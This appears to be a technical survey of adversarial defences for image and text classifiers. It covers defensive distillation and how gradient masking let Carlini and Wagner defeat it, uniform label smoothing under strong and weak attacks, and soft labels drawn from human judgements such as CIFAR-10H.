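Suppose the teacher's logits for a picture of a BMW are 10 for BMW, 6 for garbage truck and 1 for carrot. At temperature 1 the probabilities are about (0.98, 0.02, 0.00). At temperature 20 the logits are divided by 20 before the softmax, and the probabilities become (0.41, 0.33, 0.26). The order of the classes stays the same, but the wrong classes now have enough weight to affect training. The student trains on these labels at temperature 20 and is then used at temperature 1.

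A label as soft as (0.41, 0.33, 0.26) might seem to keep the student's logits close together. It does not, because training divides the student's logits by $T$ too. The student matches the label when

$$z_y - z_j = T \ln\frac{q_y}{q_j}$$

For BMW and garbage truck this is 20 × ln(0.407/0.333), or 4, which equals the teacher's gap. Training a student on the same label at temperature 1 would push its gap towards only 0.2. Hinton and colleagues reach a similar result by using the gradient to show that, at very high temperatures, distillation amounts to minimising the squared differences between the student's and teacher's logits, provided both sets average zero. Distillation at a matched temperature therefore copies the teacher's logit gaps, however large they are, while training on a soft label at temperature 1 limits them.

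Soft labels help on clean data. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors on the 10,000 test images and a smaller one made 146. When the smaller network also learned to match the large one's outputs at temperature 20, it made 74 errors.

In another test, Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student could learn about 3s only from the probability that the teacher gave to "3" on pictures of other digits. After they raised the student's bias term for "3", which was much too low, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. Evenly smoothed labels could not have taught the student to recognise 3s, because they give "3" the same probability on every picture of another digit. Teacher labels therefore contain usable similarity information, but none of these experiments involved an attack.

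### Defensive distillation

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, kept the procedure but dropped the compression, so teacher and student have the same design. Their method, defensive distillation, has four steps:

1. Train the teacher on one-hot labels with the softmax at a high temperature $T$.
2. Run the teacher on the training pictures at the same temperature and record its probabilities as new labels.
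3. Train the student on these labels, also at temperature $T$.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the student as the classifier.

Papernot and colleagues expected the soft labels to stop the student from fitting individual images too closely. If a badly written 7 looks like a 1, a label of 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1" describes it better than a one-hot label. They also showed that, for fixed logits, a higher temperature makes the output probabilities less sensitive to changes in the pixels. But the logits change during training, and the temperature returns to 1 afterwards. They suggested that the weights would retain the lower sensitivity, and said that this needed further formal analysis.

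They tested nine-layer networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with a saliency-map attack. This attack uses the network's gradients to rank input values by how much they would help to produce a chosen wrong class, then changes the most useful ones by a large amount. It repeats this until the network gives the wrong answer or the attack has changed more than 112 values. For each dataset they took 100 test pictures and aimed each at all nine wrong classes, which makes 900 attempts per network. The attack's success rates were:

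| Training | MNIST (%) | CIFAR-10 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89 | 87.89 |
| Distillation, $T$ = 1 | 91.00 | 92.78 |
| Distillation, $T$ = 5 | 24.67 | 67.00 |
| Distillation, $T$ = 20 | 1.34 | 18.23 |
| Distillation, $T$ = 100 | 0.45 | 5.11 |

Clean accuracy changed little at temperature 20, falling from 99.51% to 99.05% on MNIST and rising from 80.95% to 81.39% on CIFAR-10. A follow-up, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016), reported that the success rate of FGSM on MNIST fell from 88.03% to below 1.5% at temperature 100.

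Papernot and colleagues also tested whether simpler soft labels would work as well as the teacher's probabilities. They trained the MNIST network with 0.9 for the correct class and 0.01 for each of the others, and the attack succeeded 86% of the time, compared with under 1% for the distilled network. They concluded that the distilled network resisted the attack better because the teacher's probabilities contain information about how classes relate, which the simpler labels lack.

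The comparison does not support that conclusion, because the distilled network also trained at a high temperature, and they mention no such change for the network with plain soft labels. A fairer comparison is with distillation at temperature 1, where the attack succeeded 91% of the time. The plain soft labels did slightly better than the teacher's labels in that comparison. It is still imperfect, since a teacher that is almost always right on MNIST gives nearly one-hot labels at temperature 1.

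### Why the attacks failed

The network's logits grow during training to compensate for the temperature. Suppose a network trained at temperature 1 gives the BMW the logits 10, 6 and 1. A network trained at temperature 100 needs logits of 1,000, 600 and 100 to reach the same probabilities, because the softmax divides them by 100. The student copies these large gaps from the teacher. Carlini and Wagner (2016) measured the growth on MNIST in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. The sum of the logits' absolute values averaged 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in one distilled at temperature 100.

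At test time the division by 100 disappears but the large logits remain. The gap between BMW and garbage truck is now 400, so garbage truck gets a probability of about $e^{-400}$, or $10^{-174}$. The 32-bit numbers that these networks use cannot represent anything smaller than about $10^{-45}$, so the computer stores the probabilities as exactly (1, 0, 0). The gradient with respect to the logits, which is the prediction minus the label, is then zero:

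$$(1, 0, 0) - (1, 0, 0) = (0, 0, 0)$$

The attack computes the gradient for each pixel by multiplying these zeros by the logits' sensitivities to that pixel, so the gradient is also zero. FGSM then has no direction in which to move, an effect called gradient masking. The network's decisions are no harder to change than before, because scaling all the logits doesn't alter the linear estimate of how much the input must change.

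Papernot and colleagues interpreted the vanishing gradients as a sign of a smoother, safer network. Distillation at temperature 100 raised the number of CIFAR-10 test images with an average gradient below $10^{-40}$ from 8 to 7,908, out of 10,000. They also argued that knowing about the defence would help an attacker little, because the existing attacks were designed to be close to optimal against any network.

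### Carlini and Wagner's two refutations

Carlini and Wagner showed that the saliency-map attack was far from optimal. One version uses the softmax outputs, whose gradients vanish. Another uses the logits, but treats every change in a logit as equally important. This second version will reject a pixel that raises the target class's logit by 10 if the same pixel raises the logit of the least likely class by 15, even though the network still has no chance of predicting that class. Distillation enlarges the logits and makes this flaw worse.

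The repaired attack made two small changes. It divided the logits by $T$ before the softmax, which restores the gradients, and ranked pixels by a slightly different formula. On MNIST, with the defence at its strongest setting of $T = 100$, it produced the chosen wrong class for 96.4% of images and changed an average of 36 pixels, or 4.7% of the image. Against an ordinary network it succeeded 86% of the time and changed an average of 45 pixels. The attack was tuned for distilled networks, so the result does not prove that distillation makes networks weaker, but it gives no evidence that distillation protects them.

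Their general attack, from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, avoids the softmax altogether. To turn a picture $x$ into target class $t$, it searches for the change $\delta$ that minimises

$$\|\delta\| + c \cdot \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} z_i - z_t,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

where the logits $z$ are those of the changed picture $x + \delta$. The first term keeps the change small. The second falls as the target's logit catches up with the largest of the others, and stops falling once the target leads by $\kappa$. The constant $c$ balances the two terms, and the attack searches for a value that gives a small change. Because the second term uses logits directly, a saturated softmax has no effect on it. Croce and Hein note that extreme rescaling of the logits could in principle still disrupt this loss, since it is not independent of their scale.

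Carlini and Wagner built versions of the attack for three ways of measuring the change: the number of altered pixels, the Euclidean distance, and the largest change to any value. All three reached the target on every image, with and without distillation at temperature 100. The average change needed for a randomly chosen target, with pixel values from 0 to 1, was:

| Dataset and measure | Ordinary network | Distilled network |
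|---|---|---|
| MNIST, pixels changed | 16 | 19 |
| MNIST, Euclidean distance | 1.76 | 2.2 |
| MNIST, largest change | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-10, pixels changed | 13 | 15 |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean distance | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| CIFAR-10, largest change | 0.013 | 0.023 |

They describe the benefit as marginal, which fits MNIST better than CIFAR-10, where two of the three distances rose by about 80%. A largest change of 0.023, about 6/255, is still within the usual limit of 8/255. The table compares one ordinary network with one distilled network per dataset, so it can't show whether the increase on CIFAR-10 came from the labels, the temperature or chance.

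Distillation temperature does not seem to affect robustness on MNIST. Carlini and Wagner trained networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and found a correlation of −0.05 between temperature and the average distance to an adversarial example. But when they ran the earlier saliency-map attack on distilled networks, its success fell steeply as the temperature rose, as Papernot and colleagues had reported.

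They also broke the defence without using its gradients. They made adversarial examples on an ordinary network, setting $\kappa$ high so that the network misclassified them with high confidence, and then tried them on the distilled network. At $\kappa = 40$, all of them transferred. Distillation did make transfer somewhat harder, since a $\kappa$ of about 20 was enough for nearly all examples to transfer between two ordinary networks.

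*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) still reports the original figures for defensive distillation, a reduction in attack success from 95% to under 0.5%. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites Carlini's work and concludes that the method is not enough by itself.

### The extended version

In *Extending Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2017) accepted that their defence had masked gradients and that transfer attacks could get past it. Their revised version keeps the temperature at 1 throughout. To build the new labels, the teacher classifies each training picture many times with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network, so its logits vary between runs. The variance of the logits measures how uncertain the teacher is about the picture.

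The student has an additional "outlier" class, and its label is divided between that class and the correct one. If $\sigma(x)$ is the uncertainty for a picture and $\sigma_{\max}$ the highest in the training set, then

$$q_{\text{outlier}} = \alpha\,\frac{\sigma(x)}{\sigma_{\max}}, \qquad q_{\text{correct}} = 1 - q_{\text{outlier}}$$

Papernot and McDaniel set $\alpha$ to 0.9, so a picture with half the maximum uncertainty gets 0.55 for the correct class, 0.45 for "outlier" and 0 for every other class. These soft labels contain no information about class similarity. An uncertain 7 that looks like a 1, for example, gets no probability for "1". Papernot and McDaniel had therefore given up the kind of information that the original paper had credited with the defence's success.

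On MNIST, the new network had a clean accuracy of 97.28%, compared with 98.41% for an undefended one, and wrongly rejected fewer than 1% of normal images as outliers. FGSM and the saliency-map attack, which fooled the undefended network more than 90% of the time, mostly failed against the new one when the Euclidean size of the change was below 4, because it either recovered the correct class or flagged the image. Attacks like Carlini and Wagner's could still succeed for some settings of $\kappa$, between 2 and 2.5.

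Attacks transferred from other networks worked about as well as direct ones, which Papernot and McDaniel took as evidence against gradient masking. This is a reasonable check, and the original defence would have failed it. But they call their evaluation preliminary, and it covers only one easy dataset. The benefit may come from the option to reject an image, which ordinary soft labels do not provide.

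### Text classifiers

Defensive distillation failed on text even against an attack not adapted to it. Soll, Hinz and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Defensive Distillation For Defending Text Processing Neural Networks Against Adversarial Examples*, trained networks to classify news articles into four categories and film reviews as good or bad. Their attack works through the words of a text, starting with those that have the largest gradients. It deletes adverbs, inserts words or swaps in synonyms, common typos and words typical of one category. In one case, replacing "is" with "excels" changed the classification of a review from bad to good.

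Distillation at temperatures from 10 to 40 reduced the attack's success rate from 98.2% on news articles and 98.4% on reviews to between 96.1% and 98.1%. The attack needed slightly more changes, averaging about 4 per news article instead of 3.5. The defence also reduced clean accuracy on the reviews from 88.5% to between 78.0% and 82.5%. Soll and colleagues suggest that gradient masking had little effect because the attack uses gradients only to decide which words to try first, not how to change them.

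### Separating the labels from the temperature

Defensive distillation combines soft labels with a change of temperature between training and use. Katzir and Elovici (2019), in *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn*, tested the temperature change without the soft labels. They left out the teacher, trained a single network on the original labels at a high temperature, and then used it at temperature 1. They report that this network matched defensive distillation in both accuracy and resistance to attack on MNIST and CIFAR-10, so the apparent protection did not need soft labels.

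They also explain why some very simple attacks succeed. An untargeted attack raises the loss for the correct class, and the gradient of that loss is zero when the prediction is (1, 0, 0). A targeted attack lowers the loss for a wrong class. If the attacker wants the BMW classified as a garbage truck, the label in the loss is (0, 1, 0), and the gradient with respect to the logits is (1, 0, 0) − (0, 1, 0) = (1, −1, 0), which is as large as it can be. In their tests on two MNIST digits, a one-step targeted version of the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) defeated the defence. This part of the evidence is not fully consistent, because Carlini and Wagner had found that FGSM kept failing on distilled networks even after they divided the logits by $T$, and they could not explain why.

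Katzir and Elovici's claim that defensive distillation is highly effective against untargeted attacks holds only for attacks that follow this particular loss. An attacker who will accept any wrong answer can run a targeted attack on each wrong class in turn and keep whichever works. They also argue that nobody can block targeted attacks without destroying a network's ability to learn, because the attacks and learning rely on the same gradient. But a defence can leave the gradient in place, as adversarial training does, and make it harder to find a small change that alters the answer.

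Xuan, Yang and Li (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax*, provide figures for temperature alone, although they present the result as a newly discovered benefit of high temperatures. They trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with one-hot labels and no teacher, and attacked it at temperature 1 with a limit of 8/255:

| Training temperature | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under untargeted PGD (%) | Accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack (%) |
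|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.26 | 0 | 19.19 |
| 10 | 95.41 | 0.56 | 39.79 |
| 30 | 95.26 | 91.09 | 43.35 |
| 100 | 95.05 | 94.29 | 37.32 |

At a training temperature of 100, PGD lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point, while the other attack lowers it to 37%. Training at this temperature produces large logits, which make the gradients vanish when the network is attacked at temperature 1. Xuan and colleagues nevertheless reason that attacking at temperature 1 shows the network's true sensitivity because nothing weakens the gradients. A targeted attack, or PGD on logits divided by 100, would be a better test.

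The failure of defensive distillation is therefore mainly evidence against changing the temperature between training and use. Soft labels at a constant temperature of 1 would not produce the same rounding error. If the label gives the correct class 0.9 and the network matches it, an attacker using the one-hot label gets a gradient of 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 for that class's logit, which a computer can store without rounding it to zero.

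The same experiments contain very little evidence that soft labels help by themselves. In Papernot and colleagues' tests, the saliency-map attack succeeded 86% of the time against networks trained on plain soft labels on MNIST. Against networks trained on teacher labels at temperature 1, it succeeded 91% of the time on MNIST and 93% on CIFAR-10. The teacher labels were probably close to one-hot, since Carlini and Wagner's copy of the CIFAR-10 network classified 98% of its training pictures correctly with a loss of 0.05. A fair test of the similarity information would compare teacher labels that are soft at temperature 1 with evenly smoothed labels of the same softness, using an attack that works on the logits.

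## Uniform label smoothing and why it stops only weak attacks

Label smoothing is the simplest soft label to use at a constant temperature of 1. It needs no teacher and no similarity matrix, only a smoothing factor $\alpha$, which is the share of probability taken from the one-hot label and spread evenly over all $K$ classes:

$$q_y = 1-\alpha+\frac{\alpha}{K}, \qquad q_j = \frac{\alpha}{K} \;\text{ for each wrong class } j$$

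With ten classes and a smoothing factor of 0.1, the correct class gets a target probability of 0.91 and every other class gets 0.01. Smoothing of about this strength is a common way to improve clean accuracy. *Label Smoothing is a Pragmatic Information Bottleneck* (2025) notes that the best models still use the uniform version because it is easy to handle. Much stronger smoothing, with factors up to 0.95, seemed for a time to be a replacement for adversarial training that needed far less compute.

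### How smoothing holds the logit gaps

With even smoothing, the loss's charge for wide gaps is the same for every wrong class, $\alpha/K$ per unit of gap. *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, by Chaohao Fu and colleagues, derives how this limits the gaps $M_j = z_y - z_j$. The derivative of the loss with respect to one gap is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial M_j} = \frac{\alpha}{K} - \frac{e^{-M_j}}{1+\sum_{i\neq y} e^{-M_i}}$$

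The last term is the probability that the network currently gives to class $j$. It drives the gap wider, but it fades as the gap grows, while the charge $\alpha/K$ stays constant and pushes the other way. The two balance when every gap equals

$$m = \ln\Big(\frac{K}{\alpha} - K + 1\Big)$$

For ten classes and a smoothing factor of 0.1, the optimal logit gap is ln 91, or 4.51. With a factor of 0.9, the target is 0.19 for the correct class and 0.09 for each of the others, so the optimal gap drops to 0.75.

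Trained networks come close to these values. On CIFAR-10, Fu and colleagues found logits between about −5 and 15 with one-hot labels, between −0.55 and 4.5 with a smoothing factor of 0.1, and between −0.08 and 0.7 with a factor of 0.9. The last two ranges span 5.05 and 0.78, slightly more than the calculated gaps.

Raising the smoothing factor from 0.1 to 0.9 narrows the optimal logit gap by 83%. By the linear estimate, the network then becomes harder to fool only if the difference between the logits' input gradients shrinks by more than 83%.

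### The case for smoothing

Warde-Farley and Goodfellow (2016) first reported that label smoothing improves adversarial robustness, and they used it as a less computationally demanding substitute for defensive distillation. The survey *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) describes it as a simpler variant of distillation that helps against FGSM. However, FGSM is a weak attack because it takes only a single step.

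Goibert and Dohmatob (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing*, compared four ways of distributing the moved probability. Three of them depend on the network's current logits, so the labels change during training. For the earlier picture of a cat, with logits of 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 0 for truck, moving 0.1 gives these labels:

| Method | Where the moved probability goes | Label (cat, dog, truck) |
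|---|---|---|
| Standard | evenly to the wrong classes | (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) |
| Adversarial | to the class with the lowest logit | (0.90, 0, 0.10) |
| Boltzmann, temperature 1 | mostly to classes with low logits | (0.90, 0.01, 0.09) |
| Second-best | to the wrong class with the highest logit | (0.90, 0.10, 0) |

The adversarial version of label smoothing applies the idea of adversarial training to labels instead of images. Of all the labels that leave at least $1-\alpha$ on the correct class, it picks the one with the highest loss, which puts the remaining probability on the class to which the network gives the lowest probability.

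This comparison suggests that class similarity matters little. The second-best label is an extreme class-similarity target, with similarity measured by the network's own outputs, and the adversarial label is its opposite. Yet the differences between versions were small, with the adversarial and Boltzmann versions slightly better overall and the second-best version ahead only against the Carlini–Wagner attack.

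The loss functions partly explain why. Adversarial smoothing keeps raising whichever logit is lowest, so its loss is lowest when all the wrong logits are equal, as with standard smoothing. Second-best smoothing limits only the gap between the true class's logit and the highest wrong logit. With ten classes and 0.1 of the target probability moved off the true class, the optimal gap is ln 9, or about 2.2, compared with 4.4 under standard smoothing. The gaps to the other classes can grow without limit.

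All four versions beat an undefended network in tests on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of house-number pictures. Goibert and Dohmatob also found them competitive with adversarial training, though they used only three PGD steps for that training. The attacks were FGSM, an iterated form of FGSM, DeepFool (which looks for a small change that crosses a decision boundary) and Carlini–Wagner. A footnote concedes that they ran too few Carlini–Wagner iterations on two of the larger set-ups, and that more would have broken the networks. For a small CIFAR-10 network under FGSM with a limit of 0.05, about 13/255, the best accuracy of any method was 16%, compared with 10% for guessing.

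Their explanation of the benefit is also flawed. They adapt the linear estimate but put 1 in the numerator instead of the logit gap, and conclude that smoothing helps because it shrinks the gradient difference. By that formula, dividing all the logits by ten would make a network ten times as robust, even though none of its decisions would change.

### Smoothing combined with noise

Shafahi and colleagues measured both parts of the ratio. On MNIST with a smoothing factor of 0.75, smoothing alone reduced the gradient difference, but the logit gap collapsed, so the estimated robustness fell slightly. Adding Gaussian noise to the training images without smoothing widened the gap and slightly reduced the gradient difference. Combining noise with smoothing reduced the gradient difference sharply, because the gradients of different logits became smaller and more aligned.

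Smoothing appears to shape the network's behaviour only at the training images, while noise appears to extend the effect to the surrounding points where adversarial examples lie. The linear estimate is a rough guide on MNIST, where it predicted 57% accuracy under FGSM for an adversarially trained network that reached 95%.

Direct attacks showed the same interaction between smoothing and noise. Under 40-step PGD on MNIST, with a limit of 0.3 on pixel values from 0 to 1, the accuracies were:

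| Training | Accuracy under PGD (%) |
|---|---|
| Smoothing alone, factor 0.2, 0.75 or 0.95 | 0 |
| Noise alone, standard deviation 0.5 | 11–12 |
| Smoothing of 0.75 with the same noise | 78.4 |
| Best combination, with five times as much training | 83.6 |
| Adversarial training | 93.2 |

On CIFAR-10, label smoothing combined with noise did better than adversarial training against one version of PGD but worse against another. With a smoothing factor of 0.95 and noise with a standard deviation of 30 on the 0–255 scale, the network got 53.9% right under 20-step PGD, compared with 45.8% for Mądry's adversarially trained network. When PGD used the Carlini–Wagner loss, which works on logits, the smoothed network got 40.7% and Mądry's 46.9%. An attacker can choose the loss, so the lower figure for each network is the one that matters, and adversarial training was ahead by 45.8% to 40.7%.

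One network in their appendix, with a factor of 0.9 and the same noise, shows two warning signs of masked gradients. It was less accurate under one-step FGSM (2.0%) and on adversarial examples transferred from another network (about 10%) than under 20-step PGD (33.9%). The run may also have been faulty, because all six transfer tests gave almost exactly chance accuracy. Other smoothed networks in the same tables do not show this pattern.

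Shafahi and colleagues checked for masking, but they ran the longer attacks on a network trained with logit squeezing, a related method that adds a penalty for large logits. Nine random restarts lowered its accuracy from 52.3% to 49.9%. When the attack used the Carlini–Wagner loss, increasing the steps from 20 to 1,000 lowered accuracy from 49.7% to 40.9%, below the accuracy of adversarial training. They also plotted the loss around eight pictures and saw no irregularities that might trap an attack, but most of these plots follow random directions, which an attacker would not take.

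In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) found that logit squeezing only makes adversarial examples harder to find using gradients and provides no robustness. They warned that results under PGD depend heavily on its settings. *Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) notes, however, that squeezing can still help slightly against attacks that use no gradients.

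### Smoothing under stronger attacks

Fu and colleagues tested label smoothing by itself, without noise, on CIFAR-10 at the usual perturbation limit of 8/255. They trained networks with different smoothing factors and attacked each with 20-step PGD. Accuracy under attack became notable only above a factor of 0.3 and peaked at 0.9, so they used 0.9 in later experiments. For comparison, they trained two networks adversarially, one with Mądry's method and one with TRADES.

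Most of their attacks were variants of PGD. Three of them search more widely than the standard version:

- MultiTargeted runs PGD 18 times and changes which wrong class it aims for.
- Auto-PGD, the first of AutoAttack's four attacks, takes 100 steps and adjusts their size as it goes.
- Output-diversified initialisation runs PGD 20 times from starting points chosen to make the network's logits differ.

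The accuracies (%) were:

| Attack | Smoothing of 0.9 | Mądry's method | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean pictures) | 94.74 | 86.83 | 84.92 |
| FGSM | 67.17 | 56.88 | 64.87 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 64.01 | 52.32 | 56.12 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 74.83 | 51.24 | 55.09 |
| PGD, 40 steps | 73.15 | 51.14 | 55.89 |
| PGD, 20 steps, loss on logits | 74.10 | 50.73 | 53.69 |
| MultiTargeted | 25.02 | 50.34 | 52.55 |
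| Auto-PGD | 6.86 | 49.35 | 53.15 |
| Output-diversified initialisation | 0.15 | 49.13 | 52.71 |

The last row shows that almost every picture has an adversarial example within the limit for the smoothed network. The weaker attacks miss many of these, so smoothing looks like the best defence of the three up to the sixth row. It also has the highest clean accuracy. The adversarially trained networks lose only two or three points between 20-step PGD and the strongest attack on each.

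A transfer test, which doesn't use the smoothed network's gradients, led to the same conclusion. Fu and colleagues made adversarial examples on an ordinarily trained network and tested the defended networks on them. The smoothed network classified 8.15% of the PGD examples correctly, compared with 85.15% for Mądry's. An attacker who can train a substitute network can therefore defeat the smoothed one more easily than an attacker who has its weights and runs plain PGD.

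These results are for extreme smoothing. The usual smoothing factor of about 0.1 gives little protection even against PGD. Zhang and colleagues' result of 12.7% for uniform smoothing on CIFAR-10 also suggests this.

### Why restarts and larger steps succeed

The smoothed network has usable gradients, but they often point in directions that don't help the attack. Defensive distillation failed because large logits saturated the softmax and the gradient rounded to zero. This can't happen in the smoothed network, whose logits all lie within a range of 0.8. Computing the loss from the logits instead of the softmax, which helps attacks on distilled networks, also made almost no difference to PGD (74.10% instead of 74.83%).

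Suppose an attack can move a picture only left or right. The correct class's logit falls to the left, so the attack follows the gradient that way, but the logit reaches a local minimum while it is still the highest. To the right, the correct logit rises a little and then drops below another class's, still within the distance the attack is allowed. An attack that starts at the original picture and takes small steps gets stuck at the minimum on the left and fails. It would succeed if it started further to the right or took steps long enough to cross the rise. Fu and colleagues use a similar one-dimensional sketch, in which smoothing flattens the logit curves and moves their crossing points further apart.

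Their other measurements are consistent with this explanation. They set PGD's step size to twice the limit divided by the number of steps, so the 20-step attack takes steps half as long as the 10-step one. Accuracy was 64% against the 10-step attack and 75% against the 20-step attack. They also ran the original Carlini–Wagner attack, limited by Euclidean distance. The smoothed network's accuracy was 37.8% when the attack started from the image being attacked and 8.5% when it started from a black image. For the adversarially trained networks, the starting point changed accuracy by less than two percentage points.

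Fu and colleagues conclude that a better starting point helps the attacker most, followed by larger steps and then by varying the loss. The ranking is uncertain because the three improved attacks differ in several ways at once, including the number of restarts. They also say they don't know why training on smoothed labels produces such a surface.

### Smoothing with single-step adversarial training

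Smoothing can also inflate the measured robustness of networks that do train on adversarial examples. Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Guidance Through Surrogate*, built a deliberately flawed method, Mask-AT, to demonstrate this. For each CIFAR-10 picture it does the following:

1. Add uniform random noise of up to $\eta$ times the limit of 8/255.
2. Take one FGSM step from there.
3. Clip the result back to within the limit of the original picture.
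4. Train on the result with a smoothed label.

With one-hot labels, increasing the noise raised clean accuracy and lowered accuracy under 20-step PGD, so the attack correctly exposed the weakness. With $\eta$ at 6, PGD accuracy was 0%. Naseer and colleagues then changed only the labels. As they increased the probability taken from the correct class to 0.75, PGD accuracy rose from 0% to around 75%, which would beat most real defences.

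To show that this robustness was false, they wrote an attack guided by a second network whose gradients are not masked. Its loss pushes the target network's logits away from their values on the original image and towards the second network's logits on the altered image. The attack also rescales the target's logits. On a larger network trained with Mask-AT, accuracy was 74.5% under 20-step PGD, 72.9% under 100-step PGD and 29.7% under 50 steps of the guided attack. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 39.5% under 100-step PGD and 1.6% under the guided attack.

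Athalye and colleagues' first warning sign would not have revealed the problem, because longer PGD runs did slightly more damage than shorter ones on CIFAR-10. Increasing the number of steps alone was not enough to expose it.

Two published defences that also combine strong smoothing with single-step training show similar drops. On CIFAR-100, accuracy with feature scattering fell from 42.0% under 100-step PGD to 1.1% under the guided attack. Accuracy with an adversarial version of mixup, which trains on blends of pictures and labels, fell from 43.2% to 1.9%. Naseer and colleagues regard smoothing as the common cause. Mask-AT makes this plausible, but the other two defences differ from it in more than their labels. Removing the smoothing from each would be a more direct test.

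The masking largely disappeared when Naseer and colleagues generated the training examples with ten attack steps instead of one. Smoothing within full adversarial training is therefore a separate case, although *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) finds that uniform smoothing is inadequate in that setting for images that are hard to learn.

### How uniform smoothing erases class similarity

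Uniform smoothing gives every wrong class the same target, so it trains the network to treat them all alike. Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, showed what this does inside the network. The last layer computes the logit of class $k$ as the dot product of the picture's internal representation $x$ with a weight vector $w_k$, which acts as a template for the class. The squared distance between them is

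$$\|x-w_k\|^2 = \|x\|^2 - 2\,x^{\top}w_k + \|w_k\|^2$$

The first term is the same for every class and the last is usually about the same, so a higher logit means a shorter distance to the template. When the logits for all the wrong classes are equal, the picture is therefore close to its own class's template and equally far from all the others.

They projected the representations of three classes at a time onto a plane. With one-hot labels, the images formed broad clusters, while with a smoothing factor of 0.1, the clusters were tight and sat at the corners of a regular triangle. In one ImageNet example, they compared two similar classes, toy poodle and miniature poodle, with a fish, the tench. Without smoothing, the images spread out gradually between the poodles and the tench, so their positions roughly showed how much each poodle resembled a tench. With smoothing, that information was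 "virtually erased".

The effect of losing this information is easy to see in distillation, where the student depends on it. On MNIST, a teacher trained with dropout had an error rate of 0.67%, and its student had 0.74%. A teacher trained with label smoothing had a lower error rate, 0.59%, but its student had a higher one, 0.91%.

Müller and colleagues also estimated how much information the difference between two logits carries about which training picture was the input. They used 600 pictures from two classes, so the maximum was log 600. With smoothing, the estimate rose early in training and then fell to slightly above log 2. That is just enough to tell the two classes apart, so by then the logits carried almost no information about a picture beyond its label.

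Researchers disagree about how much information on class similarity label smoothing erases. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation*, reproduced the tight clusters but found that smoothing also moves similar classes, such as the two poodles, further apart. They consider this useful because networks find those classes hard to separate, and they see no need to know how much a poodle resembles a tench. When they averaged the outputs over all pictures of a class, the relations between classes remained, and students of teachers trained with smoothing did as well as other students or better. *Revisiting Label Smoothing and Knowledge Distillation Compatibility* (2022) also finds that smoothing moves similar classes further apart, but concludes that it does erase much of the information about how individual pictures resemble other classes.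 It also finds that distilling from such a teacher at a higher temperature spreads the student's representations back towards similar classes.

None of these three studies tested its networks against attacks. Uniform smoothing keeps similar classes well apart, but Fu and colleagues' 0.15% result shows that this is not enough for robustness. The distance between the representations of clean images does not determine how far a small change in the pixels can move them.

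The erasure also complicates comparisons between class-similarity targets and uniform smoothing. In the automobile example, one-hot labels let the network give truck a higher logit than donkey. Uniform smoothing pulls the two logits together, while a class-similarity target keeps them apart. If the class-similarity target does better, it may be because it adds useful information or only because it avoids the damage that uniform smoothing does. The shuffled target suggested earlier is a better control because it is just as uneven as the original.

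A fixed similarity matrix preserves only part of the information that uniform smoothing erases, because it still trains the model towards the same gap between its car and truck outputs for a pickup-like car and a sports car. Only labels that vary from picture to picture can preserve the difference between the two cars.

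## Soft labels taken from human judgements

People labelling pictures of cars would call a pickup-like car a truck more often than they would a sports car. Human judgements can therefore supply different labels for two pictures of the same class. A teacher network's outputs also differ from picture to picture, but they contain only what that network has learned. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues point out in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019) that nothing guarantees the network has learned the right similarities.

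Networks and people can disagree sharply about ambiguous pictures. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) asked people to label pictures that a generative network had made by blending two different digits. A digit classifier had already labelled the pictures, and on about a third of them it favoured a different digit from the one most people chose.

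Peterson and colleagues also give a statistical argument for human labels. Let $\pi_k$ be the true probability that class $k$ is the right answer for a picture, and $p_k$ the network's prediction. The expected cross-entropy on that picture is

$$-\sum_k \pi_k \log p_k$$

which is lowest when the prediction equals $\pi$. A one-hot label is the right target only if no other answer is ever correct. Nobody can observe $\pi$ directly, so they estimate it by the share of people who choose each class. This is an argument about natural pictures. An attacker picks the worst picture within a limit, so a good estimate of $\pi$ does not by itself imply resistance to attack.

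### CIFAR-10H

Peterson and colleagues collected 511,400 judgements on the 10,000 test pictures of CIFAR-10 and released them as CIFAR-10H. Each of 2,571 online participants sorted 200 pictures into the ten classes, with an obvious picture after every 20 to check their attention. About 51 people judged each picture, and its soft label is the share of judgements for each class. If 40 out of 50 people say "cat" and 10 say "dog", the label gives 0.8 to cat and 0.2 to dog.

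Most of the disagreement is over about 30% of the pictures. By the gap formula, the optimal logit gap is ln 49, or about 3.9, when one vote in 50 on a picture of an automobile is for "truck". If nobody votes for "truck", it is infinite, as with a one-hot label. CIFAR-10H therefore measures how ambiguous a picture is more than how similar the classes are. A sharp picture of an automobile may get no votes for "truck", even though automobiles resemble trucks.

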